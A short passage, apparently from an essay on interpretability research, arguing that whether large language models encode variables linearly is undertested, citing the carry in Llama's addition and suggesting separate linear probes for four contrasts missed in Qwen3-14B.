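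But researchers have barely tested the question. The August 2025 statement describes what people knew at the time, and it wasn't based on a systematic search of a large model with tools that could have found nonlinear variables. An MLP probe isn't enough, since one failed on the small recurrent networks. Researchers also tend to study variables with familiar names that appear directly in the input or output, such as weekdays and tone. Nonlinear codes might be more likely in intermediate steps, where the model uses a quantity only briefly. The carry in Llama's addition is one such quantity, and nobody has settled how the model stores it.

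Most of the variables that researchers have looked for in large models are probably encoded linearly. There is no good estimate of how many of the variables nobody has looked for are encoded this way. A sensible next step would be to train a separate linear probe on each of the four contrasts that the probe missed in Qwen3-14B, then try nonlinear probes if those fail.
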